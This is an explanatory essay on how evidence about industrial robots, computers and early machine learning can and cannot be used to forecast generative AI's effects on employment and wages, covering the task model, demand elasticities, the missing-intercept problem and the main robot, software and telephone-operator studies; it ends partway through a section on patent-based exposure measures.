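# Forecasting the labor effects of generative AI from evidence on robots and software

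## What a forecast from older automation has to assume

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Economists have measured its effects on employment and wages for decades, and most of their evidence concerns industrial robots, computers and their software, and machine learning, in which a program learns a task from data. Generative AI produces text, computer code and images in response to requests in ordinary language, and it spread through workplaces after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The record since then is short, so forecasters may take an estimate made for robots or software and use it to predict generative AI's effects on employment, wages or hiring. Such a transfer may be the best method available, but it works only if the old and new settings are alike in certain ways.

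### Which tasks each technology does

Robots weld, lift and assemble, mostly in factories. Software took over clerical work such as payroll, logistics and order processing. Economists call these tasks routine, meaning that someone can write down the rules for doing them. They were concentrated in middle-pay factory and office jobs. Those occupations shrank as robots and software spread, according to *Automation*, a research review by Restrepo (2023).

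Before language models, machine learning had already extended automation to judgements that are hard to write as rules, but each system did one narrow job. For example, lawyers used it to find the relevant documents in a case. Bessen (2019) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that paralegal employment rose while the market for such tools grew rapidly.

A single language model can draft a contract, write a program and answer a customer's complaint. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets*, notes that generative AI works from examples rather than instructions, so it can be applied to less routine tasks such as making medical diagnoses or reviewing job applications. It can therefore affect different workers than robots and software did. Economists define an occupation's exposure to a technology as the share of its tasks that the technology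 can do or speed up. Exposure to robots was high in low- and middle-wage blue-collar jobs, and exposure to software was high in middle-wage office jobs. For generative AI, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared measures from several studies and found that they converge on high exposure in high-wage occupations. They also warn that these measures capture only what is technically feasible. An exposed job may therefore shrink, grow or merely change.

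### The task model

Most economists who study automation now treat production as a set of tasks. Making a car, for example, involves designing it, buying parts and welding, and a firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Automation moves a task from workers to machines, which lowers the demand for those workers' labor (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so output grows and the demand for labor rises in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect).

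New tasks also help workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the reinstatement effect in *Automation and New Tasks*. Using a decomposition, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

The productivity effect can be small. A self-service machine that is barely cheaper than a cashier displaces as many cashiers as a much cheaper machine would, but it saves the shop almost nothing, so it adds little output that could create work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". In the task model, automation lowers the real wages of the workers it displaces only if its cost savings are small and those workers cannot easily move into other tasks. A forecast for generative AI thus needs at least two facts that no study of robots contains,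 namely how many tasks generative AI takes over and how much money it saves on each.

### One exposure, two forecasts

It also needs a fact about customers. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. The price elasticity of demand measures how much more people buy when a price falls; at an elasticity of 2, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 2%. (The true figure has a minus sign, which economists usually drop.)

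Take an occupation in which machines come to do 20% of the tasks, and suppose that the price of what the occupation produces falls by 10%. Each unit of output now needs 0.8 times as much labor as before. The quantity that customers buy grows by a factor of 0.9 to the power of minus the elasticity, written ε. Employment is output multiplied by labor per unit of output, so

new employment ÷ old employment = 0.8 × 0.9^(−ε).

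With exposure at 20%, the result is 0.84 if the elasticity is 0.5, a fall of about 16%, and 1.10 if the elasticity is 3, a rise of about 10%. The extra sales make up for the labor saved when the elasticity is roughly 2.1.

Real elasticities have covered this whole range. Bessen made what he calls very rough estimates for three American industries, early and late in their history. The last column below puts his elasticities into the formula above, so it shows results for the example, not what happened in those industries.

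| Industry and year | Elasticity estimated by Bessen | Employment change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton, 1810 | 2.13 | about 0 |
| Cotton, 1995 | 0.02 | −20% |
| Steel, 1860 | 3.49 | +16% |
| Steel, 1982 | 0.16 | −19% |
| Cars, 1910 | 6.77 | +63% |
| Cars, 2007 | 0.15 | −19% |

Bessen explains the decline by how demand changes as a product gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, people buy one set of clothes and put off buying curtains, so each drop in price leads to many new uses. Once cloth is cheap, most wants are already met and a further drop changes little. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Later productivity gains raised demand too little to offset the labor they saved, and employment fell.

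The 10% price cut matters as much as the elasticity. A cut that size would fit an occupation whose wages make up half the cost of the product, with machines that cost almost nothing to run. In Bessen's model, labor is the only cost, so the price falls in proportion to the labor saved, and an elasticity of just 1 is enough to keep employment steady. But if the machines are barely cheaper than the workers they replace and the price falls by only 2%, employment drops 15% even with an elasticity of 3.

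All of this assumes that people still do part of the work. If machines do every task, labor per unit is zero and higher demand can't bring the jobs back. Complete automation of an occupation has been rare. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. He expected complete automation to remain rare with AI for ten or twenty years, because the AI of 2019 failed badly at many things people do. AI has improved a great deal since, so this part of his forecast deserves less confidence than the arithmetic.

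### Two kinds of estimate

Forecasters can take two kinds of numbers from older studies. A reduced-form estimate measures the link between adoption of a technology, or exposure to it, and an outcome such as employment, without separating the mechanisms involved. A structural parameter is a quantity in an economic model that the modeler assumes holds across settings, such as the price elasticity of demand or the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The elasticity of substitution governs how far firms shift toward tasks that have become cheap and away from those that people still do. The worked example sets it at zero, and any higher value makes the employment result worse.

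An illustration in Restrepo's review starts with two reduced-form results. European firms that adopted robots saw sales rise by about 20% and the share of their income going to labor fall by about 10%. Restrepo then assumes that robots replace workers without college degrees, that those workers earn 70% of the firm's wages, that labor is a quarter of total costs, and that the firm faces a demand elasticity of 10. Under these assumptions, the robots must have taken 16.8% of the non-college workers' tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by 70%. Unlike the reduced-form results, these estimates can go into a model of a whole economy. But they depend on the assumptions, and a different demand elasticity would give a different cost saving. Restrepo judges that most of the evidence on automation is still reduced-form, much of it built on indirect proxies such as rankings of occupations by exposure.

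### The missing intercept

Most reduced-form studies compare exposed regions or occupations with less exposed ones. Such a comparison does not by itself show how total employment changed. Suppose an economy employs equal numbers of claims clerks and receptionists, and a new tool can do much of the clerks' work but none of the receptionists'. A year later, growth in clerk employment is 10 percentage points lower than growth in receptionist employment.

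Several different changes in employment could produce that 10-point gap. If the number of receptionists held steady and the number of clerks fell 10%, total employment fell 5%. If 5% of the clerks lost their jobs and all of them became receptionists, the number of receptionists rose 5% and total employment did not change. If the clerks' lost income reduced spending everywhere, clerk employment could have fallen 15%, receptionist employment 5%, and total employment 10%.

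Benjamin Moll's lecture notes *From Cross-section to Aggregates* put the problem into a line of algebra, which for occupations reads

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + γX.

Here yᵢ is the change in employment in occupation i, xᵢ is that occupation's exposure and X is the average exposure of the whole economy. The slope β is the extra effect of being more exposed than others. The term γX is the effect that reaches everyone. It is the same for clerks and receptionists, so a regression cannot separate it from the constant α, the intercept. This is why economists speak of a missing intercept. The effect on the whole economy is (β + γ)X. In the three histories, β is always −10, while γ is 0, 10 and −10 respectively.

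Multiplying β by total exposure gives a valid national forecast only under strong assumptions. Moll gives an example from trade, the well-known claim that Chinese imports explained a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment, which came from scaling up regional coefficients in this way. The comparison group may also be partly treated, if displaced factory workers look for jobs in services and push down wages there, as Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) describes. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, propose a statistical method for estimating the common and relative effects together. Moll doubts that any general solution exists and expects each application to need its own model.

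Current evidence on generative AI has the same feature. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to follow American workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, so employment in the more exposed group ended 19% lower than if it had kept pace. This gap doesn't measure how many of the young people in the growing occupations would otherwise have taken an exposed job. The paper presents its figures as descriptive and makes no causal claim.

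Restrepo thinks economists rely too heavily on demand elasticities when they discuss whole economies, because a high elasticity mainly moves business from one firm or industry to another. The worked example is therefore best read as a forecast for one occupation.

### Why the response might change

Any forecast that applies evidence on robots or software to generative AI assumes that the labor market will respond to the new technology as it did to the old. Evidence from before language models counts against a strong version of this assumption. Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) measured local exposure to AI by the growth of AI-related professions and found that exposure reduced employment across commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work. The effect differed from that of other capital and technologies, and it came more through services than manufacturing. Low-skill and production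 workers lost most, while workers at the top of the wage distribution gained.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gives the classic theoretical reason for doubt. Economists of the time fitted large statistical models to past data and used them to compare government policies. Lucas objected that the equations in these models describe people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the decisions, which changes the equations that were supposed to predict the policy's effect.

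Firms that expect an investment tax credit to disappear will hurry to invest while it lasts. Earlier forecasters missed this because they treated a change in the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would produce a stimulus about 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied.

Lucas was writing about policy, and in a footnote he treated technological change separately, as a source of drift that a random walk (a series of unpredictable steps) probably describes well. Applying his critique to automation is therefore an extension, though a natural one. A manufacturer who bought a welding robot knew roughly what it would do for the rest of its working life. An employer who expects next year's language model to do more than this year's may put off hiring a trainee today, before any machine can do the trainee's job, and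 a student may avoid the field for the same reason. A coefficient estimated from data on robots reflects little of this behavior. The critique does not establish how big the shift will be, and Lucas thought it only occasionally important for short-term forecasts. It matters more for a ten-year forecast than for one covering the next few quarters.

### Coefficients, parameters and patterns

How much a forecaster has to assume depends on what they carry over from the older evidence. A coefficient, such as the number of jobs lost per additional robot, requires the most assumptions. It combines the effects of which tasks the robot took over, how much it saved, how customers responded and how likely workers were to find other work, and all of these have to match for generative AI. The units also have to match, but there is no natural way to count language models per thousand workers.

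A forecast that borrows only a model parameter from older automation has to assume less. People who buy translations presumably care about price and quality, regardless of what made translation cheaper, so an elasticity of demand estimated before 2022 could still hold. Bessen expects elasticities to change slowly where new AI serves the same markets as earlier computing, but thinks prediction is much harder where AI creates wholly new products. His own table gives reason not to use an old elasticity for a market that has since become saturated. The forecaster also still has to measure what work generative AI takes over and how much it saves.

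The third possibility is a qualitative pattern, for example that occupations exposed to automation decline relative to others. According to Restrepo, studies of robots, machine tools and software all support this pattern. It is a modest claim, and easier to defend, because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

Patterns from earlier automation can stop holding. The Congressional Research Service reports that when cash machines spread through American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, the number of branches grew and so did teller employment, as tellers shifted from handing out cash to explaining the bank's services. Teller employment declined later, when banking moved online. The agency also describes a pattern that generative AI may already be undoing. Earlier technologies tended to replace people with low or middle levels of education, so workers could usually avoid being replaced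 by getting more schooling. But some of the tasks that generative AI can now do are ones that people spent years in school to learn.

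## Choosing among the robot studies

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) provides the robot estimate that forecasters are most likely to use, which is that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans with a job by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. Economists who studied other countries, other years or single firms have found smaller losses, no effect, or gains. A forecaster who applies a robot estimate to generative AI therefore has to choose one, and the choice can determine whether the forecast is for fewer jobs or more.

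### Robots by town

Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted to compare places with many robots to places with few, but no one had counted robots town by town. The International Federation of Robotics surveys suppliers and publishes the number of robots by country and industry. It defines an industrial robot as a machine that runs automatically, without a human operator, and can be reprogrammed for new tasks. This definition includes welding arms but excludes looms and elevators.

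They got around the gap with a shift-share measure, which combines national changes in each industry with the local mix of industries. They divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones and 19 industries and calculated

exposure of a zone = Σ (industry's share of the zone's workers) × (new robots per thousand workers in that industry).

The count of new robots leaves out those that an industry would have added merely by growing.

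Suppose carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A town with 20% of its workers in car plants then has an exposure of 2, and a town with 5% has an exposure of 0.5. If the employment rate in the first town falls 0.6 percentage points relative to the second, the estimated effect is −0.6 ÷ 1.5 = −0.4 percentage points for each extra robot per thousand workers. The actual regression makes this comparison across all 722 zones at once and adjusts for differences in population, industry, routine work and competition from Chinese imports.

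The comparison would mislead if something else affected both robot use and jobs. For example, a strong union might push up wages at carmakers, which then buy robots and also cut staff. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts American robot use but, by assumption, has no other connection to American jobs. Their instrument was the spread of robots through the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. If carmakers in France and Sweden are also buying robots, the likely reason is that robots have improved, not that unions in Detroit have pushed up wages. The assumption fails if some other shock hit the same industries in both Europe and the United States. As a partial check, they confirmed that the most exposed zones were not already falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

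"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that from 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a US commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. This comes to about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that disappeared because factory workers had less to spend.

They then ran the same kind of comparison for computers and other information technology, and found no negative effect on employment or wages. If anything, the link was positive. So the robot coefficient did not apply even to another technology in the same places and years, and applying it to language models is a much larger extrapolation.

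### From six jobs to three

To get from the regression to the national figures of 0.2 points and 0.42%, Acemoglu and Restrepo filled in the missing intercept with a model in which zones trade with each other. The missing intercept here includes benefits that reach every zone, such as cheaper cars and higher profits for shareholders across the country.

They took several of the model's parameters from other research, including the assumptions that robots cut the cost of a task by 30%, that one robot does the work of three people, and that buyers switch readily between the same good made in different zones. They then solved for two other parameters that would reproduce their local estimates: how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, and how strongly the supply of robots responds to their price. With these values, the model gave a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about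 400,000 jobs in all. Reasonable changes to the assumptions made little difference. Even so, they advised more caution about the national numbers than the local ones, because the national numbers depend on how zones affect each other.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also used their estimate to forecast the effect of an aggressive scenario from the Boston Consulting Group, in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple by 2025. They calculated that this would add 5.25 robots per thousand American workers and leave the employment rate 1 percentage point lower than otherwise. According to *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), the United States went from 149 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2014 to 255 in 2020, an increase by a factor of 1.7. Quadrupling in a decade requires a factor of about 2.3 in six years. The scenario thus overestimated adoption, a source of error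 separate from the estimated effect of each robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo had also warned that employment and wages might respond differently once robots became widespread.

### Results from other countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth and lowered the industries' output prices. They found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

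They also used a different instrument. As they explain in Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, they listed the tasks that robots do today and identified the American occupations that involved similar tasks in 1980, before robots were in use. The share of an industry's 1980 working hours in those occupations strongly predicted how many robots it later bought.

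Part of the disagreement with *Robots and Jobs* may come from what each design can detect. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, about two-thirds of the fall in labor demand in an exposed zone happens in services that people buy locally. When a car plant sheds workers and a nearby restaurant then closes, a comparison of towns counts both losses, but a comparison of industries assigns the restaurant's loss to an industry that uses no robots.

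Differences in design can't explain the German result, however, because Dauth et al. (2021) adapted the American method to German regions for 1994 to 2014. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024) report in *Will robot replace workers?* that Dauth et al. found a fall in manufacturing employment, but growth in other sectors kept total employment from declining. Germany had so many more robots than other countries that Acemoglu and Restrepo left it out of their instrument. If each robot eliminated several jobs wherever it was used, Germany should have lost more jobs than the United States.

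Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, found that robots raised employment in Japan. They used data from 1978 to 2017 on both the number and the price of robots. Welding robots fell in price much more than assembly robots, so prices fell more for makers of transport equipment, who do a lot of welding, than for makers of electronics. From these differences between industries, they estimated that a 1% fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. When they compared local areas instead, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%. They put the corresponding American figure at −1.6%.

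Their explanation is that Japanese manufacturers used robots to cut costs and prices, and then sold enough extra goods to need more workers. In the task model's terms, the productivity effect exceeded the displacement effect. It is less clear why this happened in Japan and not in the United States. Guarascio and colleagues suggest that results differ between countries because of industrial structure and institutions such as labor law, but these studies do not isolate which of these factors matters. Forecasters therefore have no rule for deciding whether generative AI in a given country will follow the American or the Japanese pattern.

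### Growing firms, shrinking industries

Studies of individual firms tend to have the most positive findings. Acemoglu and colleagues report that most earlier firm studies, including those from France, Spain, Canada and Denmark, found that firms that adopted robots became more productive and hired more people. In their own Dutch data for 2009 to 2020, compared with similar firms, adopters produced about 15% more and employed about 4% more people, while the share of their income that went to labor fell by about 5 percentage points.

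But adopters may grow by taking customers from their competitors. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 104, while the other loses orders and shrinks to 90. Comparing the two would suggest that robots added 14 jobs, although the industry lost 6. This pattern appears in French data. Acemoglu et al. (2020) found slightly higher employment at adopting firms, but Guarascio and colleagues report that in the same study a 20% increase in an industry's robots reduced its employment by about 3.2%. Restrepo points out that the task model predicts growth at adopting firms whatever the effect on the whole economy, so their growth is not evidence of that effect. The same caution applies to any report that companies using generative AI are hiring faster than others.

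The Dutch study, by Acemoglu and colleagues, also follows individual workers, separating those directly affected by robots, such as those who do routine blue-collar tasks, from the rest. In a first comparison, wages fell about 5.4% for directly affected workers after their firm adopted robots and rose about 3.4% for everyone else. Some of this gap arose because adopting firms, even before they bought robots, employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots do not do. When the researchers allowed for permanent differences between workers, in effect comparing each person's wages across years, the loss shrank to about 1% and the gain to about 1.5%.

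Directly affected workers were also worse off as robots spread among competing firms, even if their own employer had bought none, while other workers' wages rose.

The sample consists of people who held an industrial job at some point between 2009 and 2020, so it omits anyone who would have started in a factory during those years but never got an offer. The estimates therefore describe incumbents better than would-be entrants. This limits their use for forecasting the effects of generative AI, because much of the concern since 2022 has been about the hiring of young people.

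### The sign change after 2010

The American estimate has not been stable either. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, also measured robot exposure across 722 commuting zones, but for 2005 to 2016, and estimated its effect separately for successive five-year intervals. Exposure reduced employment in the earlier intervals and increased it in the later ones. The effect on wages also changed from negative to positive.

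Stanford HAI's *Why Robots and AI May Not Herald a Job Apocalypse* (2020) describes a 2020 draft of their paper that gives the sizes. The table lists them beside the local estimates from *Robots and Jobs*.

| Study | Years | Local jobs gained or lost per extra robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 1990–2007 | −6 |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 1990–2014 | −4 |
| Chung and Lee, 2020 draft | 2005–2010 | −45 |
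| Chung and Lee, 2020 draft | 2011–2016 | +13 to +14 |

ITIF's *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs* (2023) reports that the final paper estimates the later gain at 13 to 16 jobs per robot. ITIF, a think tank, takes this as further evidence that robots do not displace labor on balance. That conclusion is too strong, because this estimate also has a missing intercept.

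Chung and Lee trace the change mainly to the car industry, where they think digital technology and automation raised productivity and created new tasks. They also found spillovers to other industries, perhaps because busier car plants buy more parts and their workers spend more. Lee told Stanford HAI that robots take time to produce benefits, and that carmakers had begun to use robots that work beside people, lifting heavy parts while the workers handle the details.

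A less encouraging possibility is that the estimates for 2005 to 2016 partly reflect the collapse of American car production in the recession of 2008 and 2009 and its later recovery. The zones with the highest robot exposure are largely the zones that make cars. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, the car industry's share of employment accounts for 67% of the variation in exposure. They acknowledge that this leaves their estimates sensitive to other shocks to car-making areas, though for their own period they could show that robots in other industries had effects of similar size. For 2005 to 2016, any part of the slump and recovery that the controls miss would look like robots first destroying jobs and then creating them. A loss of 45 jobs per robot is hard to believe as the effect of robots alone, which also makes it harder to attribute the rebound to better robots.

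Another reading is that the effect depends on how many robots a place already has. Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, re-examined American commuting zones from 1990 to 2007 and found that the effect on employment became positive beyond a certain level of robot use. If this is right, the effect follows a curve that an average coefficient doesn't show, and a forecaster would have to know where on that curve generative AI now is. If the business cycle is the explanation, the coefficient partly measures how one industry was doing. In either case, the coefficient is a poor basis for forecasting the effects of generative AI.

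### Averaging the estimates

Combining all the studies may not remove the need to choose among them. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) pooled 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19 of them. It found minimal overall effects on both, with worse results in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. *Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) collected 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers, and their average was also close to zero.

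The average is less informative than it looks. Studies measure robots and employment in different ways, so Guarascio and colleagues converted every estimate into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1. The formula in their working paper is

r = t ÷ √(t² + df),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations. Acemoglu and Restrepo's employment estimate has a t of about −4.3 across 722 zones, which gives an r of about −0.16. The same t in a study of 900,000 people would give about −0.005. A correlation near zero can therefore come from a very large sample as well as from a weak effect, and nobody can convert it back into jobs.

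The meta-analyses are more useful for explaining why results differ. In the working paper, correlations from American data were 0.10 to 0.18 lower, depending on the specification. Studies without an instrument or similar correction tended to report more favorable employment results. Jurkat and colleagues found little overall evidence that researchers publish wage results selectively, but they found a preference for negative results in papers about the United States. That preference is a reason to suspect that the published American wage estimates, taken together, are too pessimistic, though it doesn't refute any particular paper.

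In *Do robots boost productivity?* (2025), Schneider gathered more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found that robots raised productivity slightly at best, with strong evidence that positive results were more likely to be published. If robots raised productivity less than the early papers suggested, they were closer to "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without making production much more efficient. Their effect on employment may then be a poor guide to the effect of a technology that raises productivity more.

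### No language model per thousand workers

A forecaster who settles on the American coefficient still needs a measure of AI adoption to multiply it by, and generative AI has no counterpart to robots per thousand workers. Robots are separate machines with broadly similar abilities, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data their average price ranged only from about $44,000 to $88,000 across industries. Even so, counting them is crude because, as Guarascio and colleagues note, it treats a robot installed in 1993 as equal to one installed in 2021. Counting AI models or subscriptions would not measure how much work has moved from people to machines, because a single language model can serve millions of people at once, and two firms with identical subscriptions may use them to polish emails or to process every insurance claim.

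One could try to convert the estimate of jobs lost per robot into jobs lost per unit of work automated. If a robot does the work of three people and eliminates 3.3 jobs nationwide, then automating one person's work eliminates about 1.1 jobs. On this basis, a technology that took over 10% of all work would eliminate about 11% of jobs. But the figure of three is an assumption that Acemoglu and Restrepo based on engineering studies and examples, and some of their examples put it at six or nine. If it is six and the loss per robot is unchanged, the predicted loss falls to 5.5% of jobs. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the whole American increase from 1993 to 2007 was one robot per thousand workers, or only 0.3% of all work at three people per robot.

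Prices look more promising as a unit because language models have prices too, but the Japanese estimate does not transfer well to them. It implies that employment rises 0.44% when robots get 1% cheaper. At that rate, a 90% fall in the price of using a language model would nearly triple employment in the affected industries, which is implausible. Adachi and colleagues used the price of robots partly as a stand-in for the range of tasks robots could do, reasoning that technical progress improves both together. Their elasticity therefore combines the effects of lower prices and wider capabilities in the proportions that held for Japanese robots. Those proportions may not hold for language models, which can become much cheaper without being able to do anything new, or take on new tasks at the same price.

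Manufacturing also differs from office work in where its customers live. A car plant in Michigan sells to the whole country, so most of the benefit of cheaper cars goes elsewhere, while the lost wages hurt local shops. That is why the national loss that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate is only about half the local one. Generative AI reaches some businesses whose customers are mostly nearby, such as small law firms, and others that sell worldwide, such as software companies. The ratio between local and national effects will differ between these two groups, and the ratio for factories can't be used to estimate either.

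### Patterns common to most of the studies

The studies agree more about who loses than about the effect on total employment. In the United States, the losses fell mainly on blue-collar workers in routine manual jobs, such as welders and assemblers. Low-skilled workers lost ground across the 17 countries, as did manufacturing in Germany and routine factory workers in the Netherlands. Acemoglu and colleagues cite two exceptions, a French study that found gains even for unskilled production workers and a Finnish one that found no harm to low-skilled workers, though both looked at broader categories of equipment than robots. A forecaster can reasonably expect generative AI to weaken the position of people whose main tasks it takes over, relative to their colleagues. A forecaster can also expect labor's share of income to fall at adopting firms, though by an uncertain amount.

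Studies disagree on whether robots raise or lower total employment. Estimates range from clear losses in the United States to clear gains in Japan, and the US estimates change sign within a decade. A forecast for generative AI that relies on this evidence alone should allow for either gains or losses.

The robot studies also don't support the idea that people outside the automated jobs will gain automatically. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected robots to help the most educated workers, but found no positive effect even for people with master's degrees or doctorates. They suggest that robots, unlike many computer technologies, do little to make these workers more productive, and that local services may have needed fewer highly educated workers once factory wages fell.

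## Choosing among the studies of computers, software and early machine learning

Generative AI mostly does office work, so studies of typists, clerks and telephone operators should be a closer guide to its effects than studies of welders. But software is harder to count than robots, because nearly every job involves some and no trade federation publishes how much each industry has installed. Economists therefore measure it indirectly, through patents, job descriptions or the number of programmers in a place, and few have estimated the jobs lost per unit of technology. Their studies are more informative about what happens to individual workers, because several follow the same people for ten years or more.

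### The routine-task rule

For about two decades, economists predicted the effects of computers mainly with a rule that Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks, which are those that someone can write out as explicit steps. These can be manual, like sorting parts, or mental, like keeping accounts. In their account, computers make workers in analysis and management more productive, since an analyst who no longer does sums by hand has more time to think about the results. Computers have little direct effect on work such as cleaning a room, which people find easy but can't write out as steps.

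The rule accounts for polarization. Routine jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale, so as computers spread, employment shifted toward both better-paid and worse-paid occupations. Bonfiglioli et al. ranked American occupations by their initial wage and found that the middle fifth lost 1.45 percentage points of total employment between 2000 and 2020, while each of the other four fifths gained. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, gives another reason to think in terms of tasks. After 1980, real wages fell for Americans without college degrees even though they were becoming relatively scarce.

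The rule depends on how people program ordinary computers. A programmer who can't explain what makes a letter polite can't write code that produces polite letters. A language model can write one without anyone setting down the steps, because its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including many polite letters. Language models can now do much of the medical diagnosis and legal writing that Autor, Levy and Murnane gave as examples of nonroutine work, in which they expected computers to help people rather than replace them.

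An index of routine work therefore ranks occupations by a property that no longer determines what machines can do. It would rate payroll clerks at high risk from generative AI and translators at low risk. Any coefficient that economists estimated on such an index has the same problem. Once a forecaster knows which tasks generative AI takes over, other studies of office work can still help predict what happens to the people who did them.

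### Telephone operators and the women who came later

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches and dial telephones across more than half of the network, usually converting a smaller city all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the differences in timing. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

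The number of young women working as operators dropped by 50% to 80% after a city switched. Feigenbaum and Gross also followed the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace those who had married and changed their names. Ten years later, women whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women still working, the switch raised the share who had moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

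Women who reached working age later did better. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points after a switch, but the share with any job barely changed (+0.03 points). More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Since waitressing paid less, the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 1%.

This recovery is uncertain. The estimate of 0.03 points has a standard error of 0.43, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9. A full recovery is the best estimate, but the data can't quite exclude no recovery at all, because the interval includes a loss as large as the loss of operator jobs.

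Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found other work for the young women the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed such workers before. In cities that relied on manufacturing and where the Great Depression had weakened demand, job losses seem to have outweighed this growth.

Comparing occupations would have shown the collapse in hiring of young operators but not the recovery elsewhere. The payroll data on young Americans in AI-exposed occupations have the same limitation, known as the missing intercept problem, so they don't show whether there has been a recovery elsewhere.

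But a forecaster should hesitate to assume the same recovery. Operators made up about 2% of young women's jobs, and the dial telephone only connected calls, so typing and secretarial work remained open. Generative AI can do parts of customer service, typing and secretarial work at the same time, so the jobs that people would move into may be shrinking too. The timing does not transfer either. Mechanical switching dated from the 1880s, but AT&T began its program only in the late 1910s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

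### Patents matched to paychecks

In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, revised 2025), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues looked beyond telephone operation for similar effects across the whole American economy. They selected breakthrough patents, the top tenth on a score for being unlike earlier patents and similar to later ones, and compared the wording of each with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. Webb's patent index works in a similar way, but Kogan and colleagues also separated patents that save labor from those that augment it, meaning that they make workers more productive. They had the language model GPT-4 sort tasks into routine and nonroutine, then assumed that a patent saves labor if its wording is close to the descriptions of an occupation's routine tasks and augments labor if it is close to those of the nonroutine tasks.

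A patent for processing medical savings accounts, for example, matches the routine work of insurance claims clerks, and a patent for estimating construction costs matches the nonroutine work of architects. The same patented method for copying DNA counts as labor-augmenting for biochemists and labor-saving for laboratory technicians.

Finally, they linked these measures to census data and to Social Security earnings records for 1981 to 2016. They compared workers with others in the same industry but a different occupation, or in the same occupation but a different industry. The table gives their estimates for a rise in exposure from the median to the 90th percentile.

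| Outcome | Labor-saving technology | Labor-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over 10 years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of incumbents, over 5 years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Earnings of entrants, relative to similar incumbents | no clear effect | +2.4% to +4.1% |

Surprisingly, incumbent workers lost even from technology that raised employment in their occupation. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to skills tied to older tools. Workers aged 25 to 35 lost nothing from labor-augmenting technology, but the best-paid 5% within an occupation and industry lost 4.6%, presumably because they had been the best at the old way of working. Labor-saving technology, by contrast, hurt workers of all ages and pay levels about equally, in both white-collar and blue-collar jobs.

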